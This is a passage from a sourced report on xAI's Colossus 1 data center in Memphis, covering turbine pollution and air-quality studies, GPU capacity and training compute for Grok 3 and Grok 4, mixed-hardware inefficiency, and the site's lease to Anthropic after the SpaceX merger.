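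Future projects may not need stationary-source permits for portable turbines, as the county had already assumed. The rule has a clause that would remove these turbines from the stationary category if the EPA later adopts nonroad standards for them. On 31 March 2026 the agency's head of air policy, Aaron Szabo, confirmed that it was considering such a change for generators at data centers, according to *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026). During the rulemaking, commenters had warned about air pollution from companies gathering many temporary turbines in one place, but the EPA put off that question.

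### How much the turbines could emit

Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns at high temperatures. They irritate the lungs, and in sunlight they react with other vapors to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. In April 2025 SELC estimated that the turbines at Colossus 1 emitted 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the site the largest industrial source in Memphis. The later appeal widened the range to 1,000 to 2,100 tons.

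These figures are based on manufacturers' data for the turbine models that SELC identified in the images. The appeal presents its range as the site's potential to emit, the measure that permit law uses. The estimate is strong for that purpose, because even the low end is at least four times the threshold for a major source. It is much weaker as a record of actual emissions, because the turbines did not all run at full power all year. Scaling the number down in proportion would not correct for this, since turbines produce more nitrogen oxides per unit of fuel at low power. An annual total also does not show how much pollution people breathed, which depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust and the distance to their homes.

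### What the university researchers found

The neighborhoods closest to the data center had no permanent air monitors, so researchers at the University of Memphis combined a computer model with satellite data and a short series of measurements on the ground. Their paper, *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* (Batbaatar and colleagues), covers Boxtown, 2.5 miles east of the site, and Riverview, 6.8 miles to the northeast. An EPA-recommended model of how the turbines' exhaust would spread predicted that nitrogen dioxide, sulfur dioxide and carbon monoxide would stay well below national limits. It also predicted that fine particles would rise by about 1%, from a level that was already above the limit.

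The model depends on emission figures that xAI gave the county. The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality*, an earlier report on modeling by Chunrong Jia of the same university, included the condition "if company's claims are true" in its headline. The figures may also cover only the 15 turbines with catalytic controls in xAI's permit application, since they include 94 tons of carbon monoxide a year, similar in size to the permit's 87 tons of nitrogen oxides. If the researchers took their nitrogen oxide figure from that application, it was 14 to 23 times lower than SELC's estimate for the 35 turbines. In that case the model is useful for assessing the permitted plant but not very useful for assessing the year before the permit.

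The satellite comparison by Batbaatar and colleagues, which does not depend on xAI's figures, found no significant change in fine particles after 1 September 2024, the date they use for the start of operations. However, the first turbines had arrived in June, so the "before" period may include some of their pollution. Fine particles are also a poor test of the main complaint, which was about nitrogen oxides and smog.

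TIME magazine commissioned researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to compare nitrogen dioxide levels in South Memphis before and after June 2024, using NASA and European Space Agency data. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reported that average concentrations rose by 3% and that peak concentrations in the area immediately around the data center rose by 79%.

The two universities' results don't contradict each other, because they concern different pollutants. The 79% figure is for a peak, which can reflect a few days of unusual weather, and it comes from satellites, which measure the gas in a whole column of air rather than at breathing height. Weather or traffic could explain the 3% change in the average. The area also has a refinery, a steelworks and a TVA gas plant, and a before-and-after comparison of one place cannot separate the turbines' effect from that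 of these other sources. The satellite result is consistent with SELC's emission estimates, but it does not establish how much of the increase xAI caused.

### The city's two days of tests

The City of Memphis, which does not regulate air quality, commissioned its own tests after months of criticism. Contractors took samples on 13 and 16 June 2025. The city's *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025) lists sites including City Hall, a church on Fields Road and the Links at Whitehaven. At City Hall, the contractors fastened the equipment to a pole under the building's overhang for about ten and a half hours.

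The city said that none of the ten pollutants reached a dangerous level. The Memphis Flyer reported that xAI welcomed the results as independent evidence. MLK50 (2025) pointed out that the city's news release called the results both "only a snapshot in time" and "definitive and reassuring". Two days of sampling support only the first description. The samples make it unlikely that pollution at those places was extreme on those days, but a sample collected over many hours can hide a short peak, and results can change with the wind or the number of turbines running.

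SELC called the analysis flawed, mainly because the city had not measured ozone. *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions* (De Chant, 2025) quoted the group as saying the reason for the omission was unclear. Ozone was an obvious concern because four of the region's five monitors had recorded levels above the federal limit, according to a petition SELC had sent to the EPA that month. But ozone often forms many miles downwind of where the gases that produce it are emitted, so measuring it at three places for two days would have shown the levels there without showing how much xAI had contributed.

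Batbaatar and colleagues cite two days of tests in June 2025 as confirmation of their model for fine particles, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde. These were probably the same tests, which would mean the two findings are not fully independent. The researchers acknowledge that the equipment could not detect low levels of benzene, sulfur dioxide and several other pollutants, and they call for long-term monitoring in the neighborhoods.

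### Asthma and hospital visits

Opponents often cite the area's health record. *'How come I can't breathe?'* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that this part of South Memphis led Tennessee in emergency department visits for asthma when xAI arrived, and that none of the 35 turbines had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. Boxtown also has a long history of industrial pollution. A 2013 study put the cancer risk from toxic air in southwest Memphis at four times the national average.

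These figures show that many residents were especially vulnerable to more pollution, but not that the turbines sent more people to the hospital. To test that, researchers would need to compare the change in asthma visits after June 2024 with the change in similar neighborhoods farther away, and to account for weather, smoke and respiratory infections. The 2013 cancer rate predates the turbines, which arrived in 2024, and any cancers they caused would take years to develop.

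## Late 2024 to the end of 2025: expansion to about 230,000 GPUs and the Grok models trained there

xAI more than doubled the number of GPUs in the building during the dispute over the turbines in Memphis. When Colossus opened in September 2024, Fortune reported that Musk intended to double it within months. By July 2025 the site had about 230,000 GPUs, and xAI had used it to train two generations of Grok.

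### Capacity by date

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates.

| Date | GPUs | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| 17 February 2025 | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| 22 July 2025 | The same, plus 30,000 B200s | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| 17 September 2025 | No reported change | 209,000 | 268 MW | $10.2 billion |
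| 7 November 2025 | No reported change | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |

The February date is approximate. Epoch AI chose it because it roughly matches Musk's statements and because xAI reported that day that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. The last 50,000 could have started running somewhat later. Most of the chips had been there for months by May, when the second substation completed the first phase of the project. BigDATAwire's *Colossus AI Hits 200,000 GPUs as Musk Ramps Up AI Ambitions* (2025) nevertheless reported that month that the cluster had only just reached full capacity.

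The July figures come from a post by Musk, which LatestLY quoted. He wrote that 230,000 GPUs were "operational for training Grok" in a single cluster and that xAI's cloud providers were handling inference, which means running the trained models for users.

The drop in September reflects the replacement of the chillers, not any reported removal of chips. An image from 19 October shows construction still under way. Epoch AI assumed that capacity recovered on 7 November, based on when xAI expected to connect the third substation. The first image to show the finished work is from 11 February 2026. Capacity may therefore have been reduced for less than two months or for nearly five, and xAI may have kept more chips running than the estimate implies.

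Epoch AI calculates cost from its estimate of power. When the power estimate fell in September and rose in November, the cost estimate fell by $2.7 billion and then rose by the same amount, although xAI had neither recovered nor spent that money.

### Power and cost per GPU

Dividing each addition's power and cost by its number of chips gives the following figures.

| Chips | IT power per GPU | Cost per GPU | Cost per H100-equivalent |
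|---|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 (Hopper) | 1.39 kW | $53,000 | $53,000 |
| Second 100,000 (Hopper) | 1.39 kW | $52,000 | $52,000 |
| 30,000 B200s (Blackwell) | 2.07 kW | $80,000 | $32,000 |
| Whole site | 1.48 kW | $56,000 | $47,000 |

These costs include each chip's share of the building, the cooling and the network. The difference between the first two rows is only rounding.

The power figures are more reliable. Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the whole site's power at about 300 megawatts in September 2025, or 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, 12% below Epoch AI's figure.

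The cost figures are the same power figures multiplied by Epoch AI's general rule of $38,000 per kilowatt, so they can't show whether xAI paid more or less than other companies. Blackwell is about 40% cheaper in the table for the same computing power only because the chip does more arithmetic per watt. The real saving could be larger or smaller, depending on what Nvidia charged xAI. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus lists $12.7 billion of capital expenditure for its AI segment in 2025, but that total also covers Colossus 2, so it can't be used to work out the saving either.

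### Grok 3

On 17 February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3, the first model it trained at Colossus 1. Training a model like this has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

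xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 in early January, according to Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. The first 100,000 H100s therefore probably did most of the work, and that is the number in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025). The headline of Capacity Media's *Musk to double xAI's Colossus cluster to 200K GPUs for Grok 3* had linked the expansion to this model, but most of the new chips probably arrived too late for anything but the final stages.

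xAI described the amount of computation in two ways. At the launch its researchers said that Grok 3 had taken 10 to 15 times as much as Grok 2, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The company's written announcement, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), claimed "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", which would include those of its rivals. Outsiders can't check the second claim, because the other leading developers do not publish such figures.

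xAI also gave a total of 200 million GPU-hours, according to Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours*. That fits the calendar. All 100,000 chips were apparently running by about 25 September, which left roughly 100 days until pretraining ended. In that time the cluster could have supplied at most 240 million GPU-hours, so Grok 3 would have taken about 83% of them. That is a high share, but plausible for a cluster with one main job, and some of the hours may have come before or after this period.

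The announcement compared Grok 3 with four rivals, all answering without extended reasoning. Grok 3 scored 75.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 65.0%. Grok 3's lead in programming was larger, at 57.0% to 40.2%. It was less than a point ahead of Google's Gemini 2.0 on a broad test of knowledge and slightly behind on a test of short factual questions. An early version of Grok 3 also took first place in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

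xAI chose the tests and the opponents, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was already nine months old. The best reasoning scores also depended on extra computation for each question. Grok 3 got 93.3% on a mathematics competition when it could answer every problem 64 times and submit its most common answer. But *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an outside summary, reported that the smaller Grok 3 mini beat OpenAI's o3-mini on three tests even in its usual mode. Less than two years after its founding, xAI had caught up with the leading developers, and having the largest known cluster was probably a major reason.

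### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Musk did not report the Blackwell chips until 13 days later, and xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes the cluster as having 200,000 GPUs, so Hopper chips must have done nearly all of the training. This time xAI concentrated on reinforcement learning, which it says it ran "at pretraining scale".

Accounts differ on whether the tenfold increase in computation from Grok 3 to Grok 4 applied to reinforcement learning or to all training. xAI said it had used 10 times as much for reinforcement learning, according to Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Musk said that all training had grown tenfold with each generation, giving Grok 4 "100 times more training than Grok 2", as quoted by R&D World. The outside summary *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* also applied the tenfold increase to the whole model.

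Musk's version cannot be true of chip time. If Grok 3 took 200 million GPU-hours, Grok 4 would have needed 2 billion. Colossus 1 could have supplied only about 1.1 billion between September 2024 and Grok 4's release, even with every chip running nonstop, and Grok 3 had already used some of those. Musk may also have been counting better software, since xAI reported a sixfold gain in training efficiency. More likely, he applied a figure for reinforcement learning to the entire training process.

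"Pretraining scale" is also ambiguous because it could refer to chip time or to the number of operations. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many long attempts at each problem, and GPUs complete fewer operations per second when generating text than when pretraining a model. xAI could have spent equal chip time on both stages and still performed several times fewer operations in reinforcement learning.

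Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 51 days on 200,000 chips. To estimate the electricity used, it starts with the 700 watts an H100 draws at full power and roughly doubles that to cover other computing equipment. It then adds 20% for cooling and electrical losses and assumes that average use is three quarters of the peak. The result is 310 gigawatt-hours, as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. At a typical rental price of about $2 per H100-hour, the training would have cost $490 million, less than 5% of the estimated cost of building the site up to that point.

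The group warns that these estimates are very uncertain because they rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. The total is only 23% higher than the 200 million GPU-hours reported for Grok 3, so the two figures may count different things. The estimates also leave out the experiments and abandoned models that precede the final version, which Epoch AI says take many times as much computation as the final training run.

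Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and has listed it as the largest known training run. Spread over 246 million GPU-hours, that averages a little more than a quarter of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Counts of H100-equivalents are based on peak speed, so they greatly overstate the useful work a cluster does in practice.

Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported, citing xAI, that Grok 4 was the top-scoring model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, scored 50.7% on the text-only questions. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, Grok 4 scored 15.9%, compared with about 8.6% for Claude Opus 4. In a simulation of running a vending-machine business, Grok 4 finished with $4,694, more than twice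 as much as Claude. Ten months later, Claude's developer, Anthropic, agreed to take over the cluster on which xAI had trained Grok 4.

These results are now history: in December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Grok trails them.

### How the building ended up with mixed hardware

xAI expanded the site in stages, and Nvidia's products kept changing. When Musk announced the opening in September 2024, he said that the cluster would double to 200,000 GPUs, including 50,000 H200s, as Fortune reported, and xAI installed that mix. Lockwood, who keeps notes on large supercomputers, gives a different plan, for 100,000 H200s. The 30,000 Blackwell chips then added a second generation.

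xAI added 30,000 Blackwell chips alongside its 200,000 older GPUs instead of replacing them, which gave it more computing power sooner. Replacing them would have kept the hardware uniform. With 340 megawatts for its computers, the building could run about 164,000 B200s, the equivalent of 415,000 H100s and 50% more computing power than it has now. But xAI would have had to take out 200,000 GPUs, some of them only a few months old, when it needed every chip it could get.

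The new chips were also connected differently. In a Hopper server, very fast direct links join eight GPUs, and data sent to other servers travels over the slower Ethernet network. The Blackwell system, called the GB200 NVL72, uses similar direct links to join all 72 GPUs in a rack. Each rack has about 13 terabytes of GPU memory, roughly the same as 12 H200 servers or 20 H100 servers, so a very large model that fits in one rack has to be split among many Hopper servers. A training job that uses both types has to split the model differently on each, and in synchronous training the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones.

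The racks also produce different amounts of heat. By Epoch AI's estimates, 72 B200s and their share of other equipment draw about 150 kilowatts, compared with about 90 for the 64 Hopper chips in one of the original Supermicro racks.

In the autumn of 2025 the building also had two kinds of cooling equipment outside. The original air-cooled chillers used fans to release heat into the air, while the new cooling towers removed it mainly by evaporating water. By 11 February 2026 xAI had disconnected or removed all the air-cooled chillers, but the mixture of chips and networks remained when Anthropic arrived.

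Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 750 million liters of water, roughly three quarters of it at the data center and the rest in generating electricity. The on-site figure is based on an average for data centers in general, so it is probably too high for the first half of 2025, when Colossus 1 still relied mainly on air-cooled chillers, and more realistic for the period since the site switched to cooling towers.

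### One million GPUs

In early December 2024, xAI announced plans to expand Colossus to one million GPUs, 10 times as many as it had opened with. The old factory could not have held nearly that many. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the computers alone would need about 1,400 megawatts with a million Hopper chips, or about 2,100 megawatts with a million B200s. That is four to six times the building's current IT power. The estimated cost would be $53 billion to $79 billion.

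On 7 March 2025 xAI acquired a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and two adjacent properties, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. This second site became Colossus 2. xAI still installed its 30,000 B200s in the first building, probably because it already had power and cooling and the warehouse did not. Later purchases went to the new site. In his July post, Musk wrote that the first of 550,000 newer chips would start running there within weeks.

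SpaceX later wrote in its prospectus that existing data centers "cannot be easily retrofitted for new compute hardware", and that a company that wants more capacity therefore usually has to build a large new one for a particular generation of chips. SpaceX was arguing for data centers in orbit, so it had a motive to stress the drawbacks of those on the ground. Some retrofitting is also possible, since more than a quarter of Colossus 1's computing power comes from chips that xAI added after the building was full of older ones. But even that modest addition came with a different network and denser racks, and xAI could design Colossus 2 for Blackwell from the beginning.

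In July 2025 Musk also changed the unit of the target from GPUs to H100-equivalents, setting a new goal of 50 million within five years, about 180 times the capacity of Colossus 1. Whether xAI has reached the original goal of one million depends on the unit. In June 2026 SpaceX put the combined computing power of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 at about 1.0 gigawatt. If the chips at Colossus 2 draw about as much power as B200s, that comes to roughly 550,000 GPUs, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

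## Early 2026: why the owner stopped using the site for its own models

xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on Colossus 1. When SpaceX announced its deal with Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing out the site because "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2" (quoted by Ji in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*).

Five weeks later, Bloomberg published a less flattering explanation from unnamed people familiar with the matter. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) reports that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working as one cluster, but had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to the other two.

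### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Bloomberg's sources blamed slow connections to the other campuses, which are more than 10 miles away, and said that aging network equipment and a mixture of chips worsened the problem. SpaceX decided that renting out the site would be worth more than having its engineers keep fixing it. Bloomberg calls the other campuses Colossus 2 and 3, while SpaceX's prospectus groups them as Colossus II, with addresses on Tulane Road in Memphis and Stateline Road in Southaven, Mississippi.

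Both accounts could be true. If SpaceX tried to join the campuses and failed, it would have had to train on the newer ones alone, as Musk said it did. The accounts differ on whether the company still wanted Colossus 1 for training. Musk implied that training had moved to better machines and the building was no longer needed, while Bloomberg's sources said the company planned to use the building until the plan to join the campuses failed. Neither account dates the move, so the order of events remains unclear.

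SpaceX's filings support Musk's account of where training took place. In a confidential draft of its prospectus, which mentions events of March 2026, SpaceX described the Southaven site as "designed to train our next-generation Grok 5". By June, it reported that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus II. The company had therefore assigned its next major model to the newer campuses before it announced the Anthropic deal, though it may have had a different plan earlier.

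The newer campuses may have been able to replace Colossus 1 well before that. By 22 August 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2, enough to cool about 110,000 GB200 chips. If each counts as one B200, that is about 278,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the size of Colossus 1. The chiller count does not show how many chips xAI had installed.

There is also some evidence for a joint cluster. Babu and Hu reported that executives told potential recruits they would have access to a training cluster equal to one million H100s. SpaceX's June power figure implies a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which the newer campuses had roughly 810,000. The executives were therefore either including Colossus 1 or rounding up considerably.

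SpaceX also claimed in both filings to be the first company with a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning one that works as a single machine. This claim is weak evidence that the campuses ever worked together, because SpaceX also made it in the draft, where it put its total at only 0.7 gigawatts.

Some retellings went further than Bloomberg, such as The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which stated that SpaceX had rented out the site because it could not make it work for its own models, not because it had spare capacity. But the reported failure was in making Colossus 1 part of a larger system. xAI had already trained two major models there, and Ludlow also wrote that SpaceX was not fully using the site.

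### What a mixture of chips costs

In the simplest form of synchronous training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a share of the data. The groups then average their calculated changes and update every copy before the next step begins. Each step takes as long as the slowest group needs, plus the time to exchange the changes.

A B200 is about 2.53 times as fast as an H100 at peak. If every GPU at Colossus 1 gets an equal share of the work, each B200 finishes in about 40% of the time an H100 takes, then sits idle until the H100s finish. The 30,000 B200s then contribute no more than 30,000 H100s would, so the cluster performs like 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, a loss of about 17%.

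Engineers can recover much of this loss by giving the faster chips more work. If each B200 gets twice as much work as an H100, it still finishes first, but the cluster now performs like 260,000 H100s. If each B200 gets two and a half times as much, the cluster performs like 275,000. The table adds the same calculation for Colossus 2, assuming its chips are as fast as B200s.

| Chips and division of work | Effective size in H100s | Share of peak |
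|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, equal shares | 230,000 | 83% |
| Colossus 1, two shares per B200 | 260,000 | 94% |
| Colossus 1, two and a half shares per B200 | 275,000 | Almost 100% |
| Colossus 2 alone, equal shares | 810,000 | 100% |
| Both sites together, equal shares | 550,000 | 51% |

These are upper limits because a B200 is not exactly 2.53 times as fast on every task, each chip needs enough memory for its larger share, and engineers have to tune the software separately for each type. Engineers can also avoid the problem by leaving the B200s out and using them for other work.

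The loss also depends on the mix of chips. Tom's Hardware cited a report in which Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, counted 20,000 GB200s. That count would reduce the loss to 12%. If each of Musk's 30,000 GB200s contained two GPUs, the loss would be 26%. The loss from unequal speeds depends on the proportions of fast and slow chips, not on their total number, although Tom's Hardware called the effect "exponential" at 220,000 chips. Delays from random faults do depend on the total, because a larger cluster is more likely to have at least one chip running late.

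Ludlow mentions "some older accelerators" besides the Hopper and Blackwell chips. Musk's breakdown doesn't include any, but if they did an equal share of the work in the same training run, they would slow it further.

Engineers could mostly work around the mix of chips within Colossus 1, but it was a much bigger problem for the plan to join the campuses. If the work had been split equally among the chips, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together would have trained a model about a third more slowly than Colossus 2 alone, because every Blackwell chip would have had to wait for the Hoppers. This would still be true if Colossus 2 were larger than SpaceX's power figure implies. Even a perfect division of work would have made training only about a third faster than on Colossus 2 alone, and SpaceX would have had to build and maintain a complicated system to achieve it.

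### Distance, bandwidth or old equipment

Bloomberg's sources complained of latency, the time a message takes to arrive, but distance alone would add little. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so it covers 10 miles in about 80 microseconds (millionths of a second), and a message and its reply take about 160. Real cables rarely follow a straight line, but doubling the distance would bring the round trip to only about 320 microseconds.

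A training step takes far longer than that. Ceramic, an AI company, worked through the figures for Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each step took roughly six seconds on about 16,000 GPUs. A 160-microsecond round trip is less than 1/30,000 of that time. Even a thousand round trips in a row would take 0.16 seconds, less than 3% of the step.

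Latency would matter more if engineers split a single copy of the model between campuses, because its parts would have to exchange results many times within each step. Engineers normally keep such parts in the same server or rack. The campuses could instead hold complete copies and exchange only the combined changes at the end of each step.

SpaceX expects its future models to have several trillion parameters. For a model with three trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every campus would have to send about 6 terabytes, or 48 trillion bits, in that exchange after each step. A single 800-gigabit-per-second connection would take a minute, ten times as long as the Llama 3 step. A hundred such connections would take 0.6 seconds, and engineers could reduce the delay by starting to send results before the step ended. These figures are illustrative, because SpaceX has not published the capacity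 of its links or how it divided its models.

Bandwidth is therefore more likely than distance to be the limit. Old equipment may be the reason bandwidth is low, and it can also cause delays when a message waits at a congested switch or is lost and has to be resent. Even a rare delay on one link can hold up hundreds of thousands of chips. This fits Ludlow's explanation, that older or lower-bandwidth links create delays, better than it fits a limit set by 10 miles of fiber.

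The network at Colossus 1 was less than two years old, so it was "aging" only by the industry's standards. xAI had chosen it to connect chips inside one building. SpaceX could presumably have installed more fiber and newer switches, or let each campus train for many steps between exchanges, though that might have made the model worse. If so, it gave up on the three-campus cluster because the extra speed wasn't worth the time and money, and a customer would pay for the old chips as they were.

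### The 11% figure

Many reports on the deal also mention that xAI was using only 11% of its computing power. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had taken charge of xAI, told staff in April 2026 that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors and that the training performance of its computers was "embarrassingly low", according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. The Information then reported the figure as about 11%, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo.

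The Information's 11% figure described xAI's whole fleet of around 500,000 GPUs, more than twice the number at Colossus 1. Mujtaba's headline, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, also referred to the whole fleet but made it sound as if nearly nine in ten chips were idle. Tom's Hardware then attributed the figure to the mix of chips at Colossus 1. Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* applied it to that building alone. No published source gives a separate figure for Colossus 1.

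The measure is called model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes, so:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

In the Llama 3 example, each GPU had to do about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations in every step. An H100 at its peak 16-bit speed could do that in 2.4 seconds. The step took about six seconds, so the MFU was 40%. All the chips were in use, but they spent part of the time moving data, waiting for each other or working below their theoretical speed.

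An MFU of 11% therefore doesn't mean that 89% of the GPUs were switched off. Some may have been idle because, according to The Information, researchers often run a burst of training and then stop to study the results. Idle chips lower the figure only if the company includes them in the calculation, and The Information doesn't say whether xAI did.

The percentage also depends on which peak speed is used. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so the same Llama 3 run would score only 20% against the 8-bit peak. Ceramic considers about 20% typical for models that train in 8-bit arithmetic and use only some of their parameters for each token. Mujtaba compared xAI's 11% with 43 to 46% at Meta and Google, which would make xAI about a quarter as efficient. If xAI had used the 8-bit peak and the others the 16-bit one, xAI would still be only about half as efficient. A researcher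 at a rival company told The Information that most competitors struggled to pass 40% but that 11% was "appallingly low".

Mixed chips alone cannot explain a result that bad. At Colossus 1, a loss of 17% would reduce an MFU of 40% to about 33%. Even a single training run that split the work equally across the entire fleet would reduce it only to about 20%. Poor software, network delays, failed runs and idle time must account for the rest. Nicolls promised a significant improvement within two months, which was too little time to replace the hardware, so he probably thought better software and management could fix much of the problem.

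The low figure does help explain how SpaceX could give up the site. Colossus 1 provided roughly a quarter of the company's computing power. If utilization was 11% across all of xAI's chips, the company could do the same amount of training without Colossus 1 by raising utilization to just under 15% on the others. Improving the software would have been much cheaper than building another data center. As The Innovation Attorney pointed out, the prospectus gives no utilization rate, so investors cannot check whether xAI has raised it.

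### Why the hardware suits inference better

In inference, separate groups of chips can run separate copies of the model. A copy on Hopper chips may answer more slowly than one on Blackwell chips, but neither has to wait for the other, so each additional B200 contributes its full speed. An operator can also run the largest models on the Blackwell racks and smaller ones on the Hopper servers.

Memory is also more important in inference than in training. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the parameters they need from memory. This often takes longer than the arithmetic. Counting the 50,000 H200s in H100-equivalents can therefore understate how useful they are for inference.

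The links to other campuses hardly matter when a model is answering users, because a written answer is usually a few kilobytes and no user would notice a delay of 160 microseconds. Demand is also steadier than in research, according to The Information, so an operator can keep more of its chips busy. Anthropic needed this kind of capacity to serve its users.

The chips' limitations made Colossus 1 less valuable for training a single very large model, but xAI could still have used it for inference. It could also have run the text-generating part of reinforcement learning there, since that work resembles inference and tolerates mixed hardware fairly well.

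SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1 partly because demand for Grok was weak. Downloads fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, according to The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story*. But downloads measure new installations rather than use, and SpaceX reported that the number of people using Grok's AI features each month rose from 89 million in December to 117 million in March. Even with this growth, SpaceX evidently did not expect to need all of its chips to serve Grok's users.

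### The merger and the share sale

SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026. The all-share deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, StorageNewsletter reported. Before the merger, xAI's investors were betting mainly on Grok and on X, the social network xAI had bought in 2025. Afterwards, the data centers belonged to a company with a profitable satellite internet service and plans to go public within months.

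The AI unit was losing a lot of money. The prospectus gives the unit's results next to those of Starlink, the satellite business, which SpaceX reports as Connectivity.

| | AI, 2025 | AI, first quarter of 2026 | Connectivity, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$6.4 billion | −$2.5 billion | +$1.2 billion |
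| Capital expenditure | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion | $1.3 billion |

In the first quarter of 2026, the AI unit accounted for about a sixth of SpaceX's revenue and about three quarters of its capital spending. The company's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion that quarter, and it had $29.1 billion of debt, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX made a profit of $791 million in 2024 but lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.28 billion in the first quarter of 2026, The Decoder reported. These figures include xAI's results from the years before the merger.

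SpaceX nevertheless hoped to raise up to $75 billion at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted that this valuation depended heavily on expectations of growth, since about 200 large American companies had more revenue. Leasing out Colossus 1 was a quick way to show growth, because SpaceX had already paid for the chips. One month of Anthropic's full fee, $1.25 billion for capacity at both Colossus sites, exceeds the AI unit's revenue for the whole first quarter.

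SpaceX made its prospectus public on 20 May, two weeks after announcing the deal. The timing suggests that the share sale was part of the motive, but doesn't prove it. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) thought that financial engineering before the sale, a real shortage of computing power, and a talent for building data centers all probably played a part. Anthropic was certainly short of computing power, since it had been limiting its customers' use at busy times, and SpaceX could have found a paying tenant even if it hadn't been planning a share sale.

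xAI was also in no position to make full use of its computers. Musk wrote in March that the company "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt. Business Insider reported that eight of its founding engineers had left since January and that it had cut dozens of jobs since February. By 7 May, Musk was the only co-founder left, according to Wayt (2026), in *SpaceX and xAI*. Joining three campuses of different chips is difficult even for a stable team, and Nicolls had just put new people in charge of pretraining and computing infrastructure.

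Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, concluded that the deal undercut the idea that Grok would remain among the leading models, because a company trying to stay at the frontier does not give up training or inference capacity. SpaceX, however, said in its prospectus that it had enough capacity for both its own models and its customers, and could take capacity back if necessary. Ludlow reported that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, also said the company had not given up on Grok.

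SpaceX's later deals strengthen Mollick's argument because they include capacity at Colossus 2, a newer campus. The agreements with Anthropic cover about 325,000 GPUs, roughly 100,000 more than Colossus 1 contains, and the additional GPUs are at Colossus 2. Saleem reports that SpaceX has also rented out Colossus 2 capacity to Google and to Reflection, another AI developer. Old chips and slow links may explain why SpaceX offered Colossus 1 first, but they cannot explain the Colossus 2 deals. The decision to rent out so much computing power had more to do with what customers would pay and how little xAI was getting from its own chips.

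*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Musk was openly warning engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offense, because Anthropic and Google were paying billions to rent the same capacity.

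## May 2026: the handover to Anthropic

### Anthropic's shortage

Anthropic wanted Colossus 1 because demand for Claude was growing faster than the company could add chips. Anthropic (2026) reported on 6 April that its run-rate revenue, the current pace of sales projected over a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

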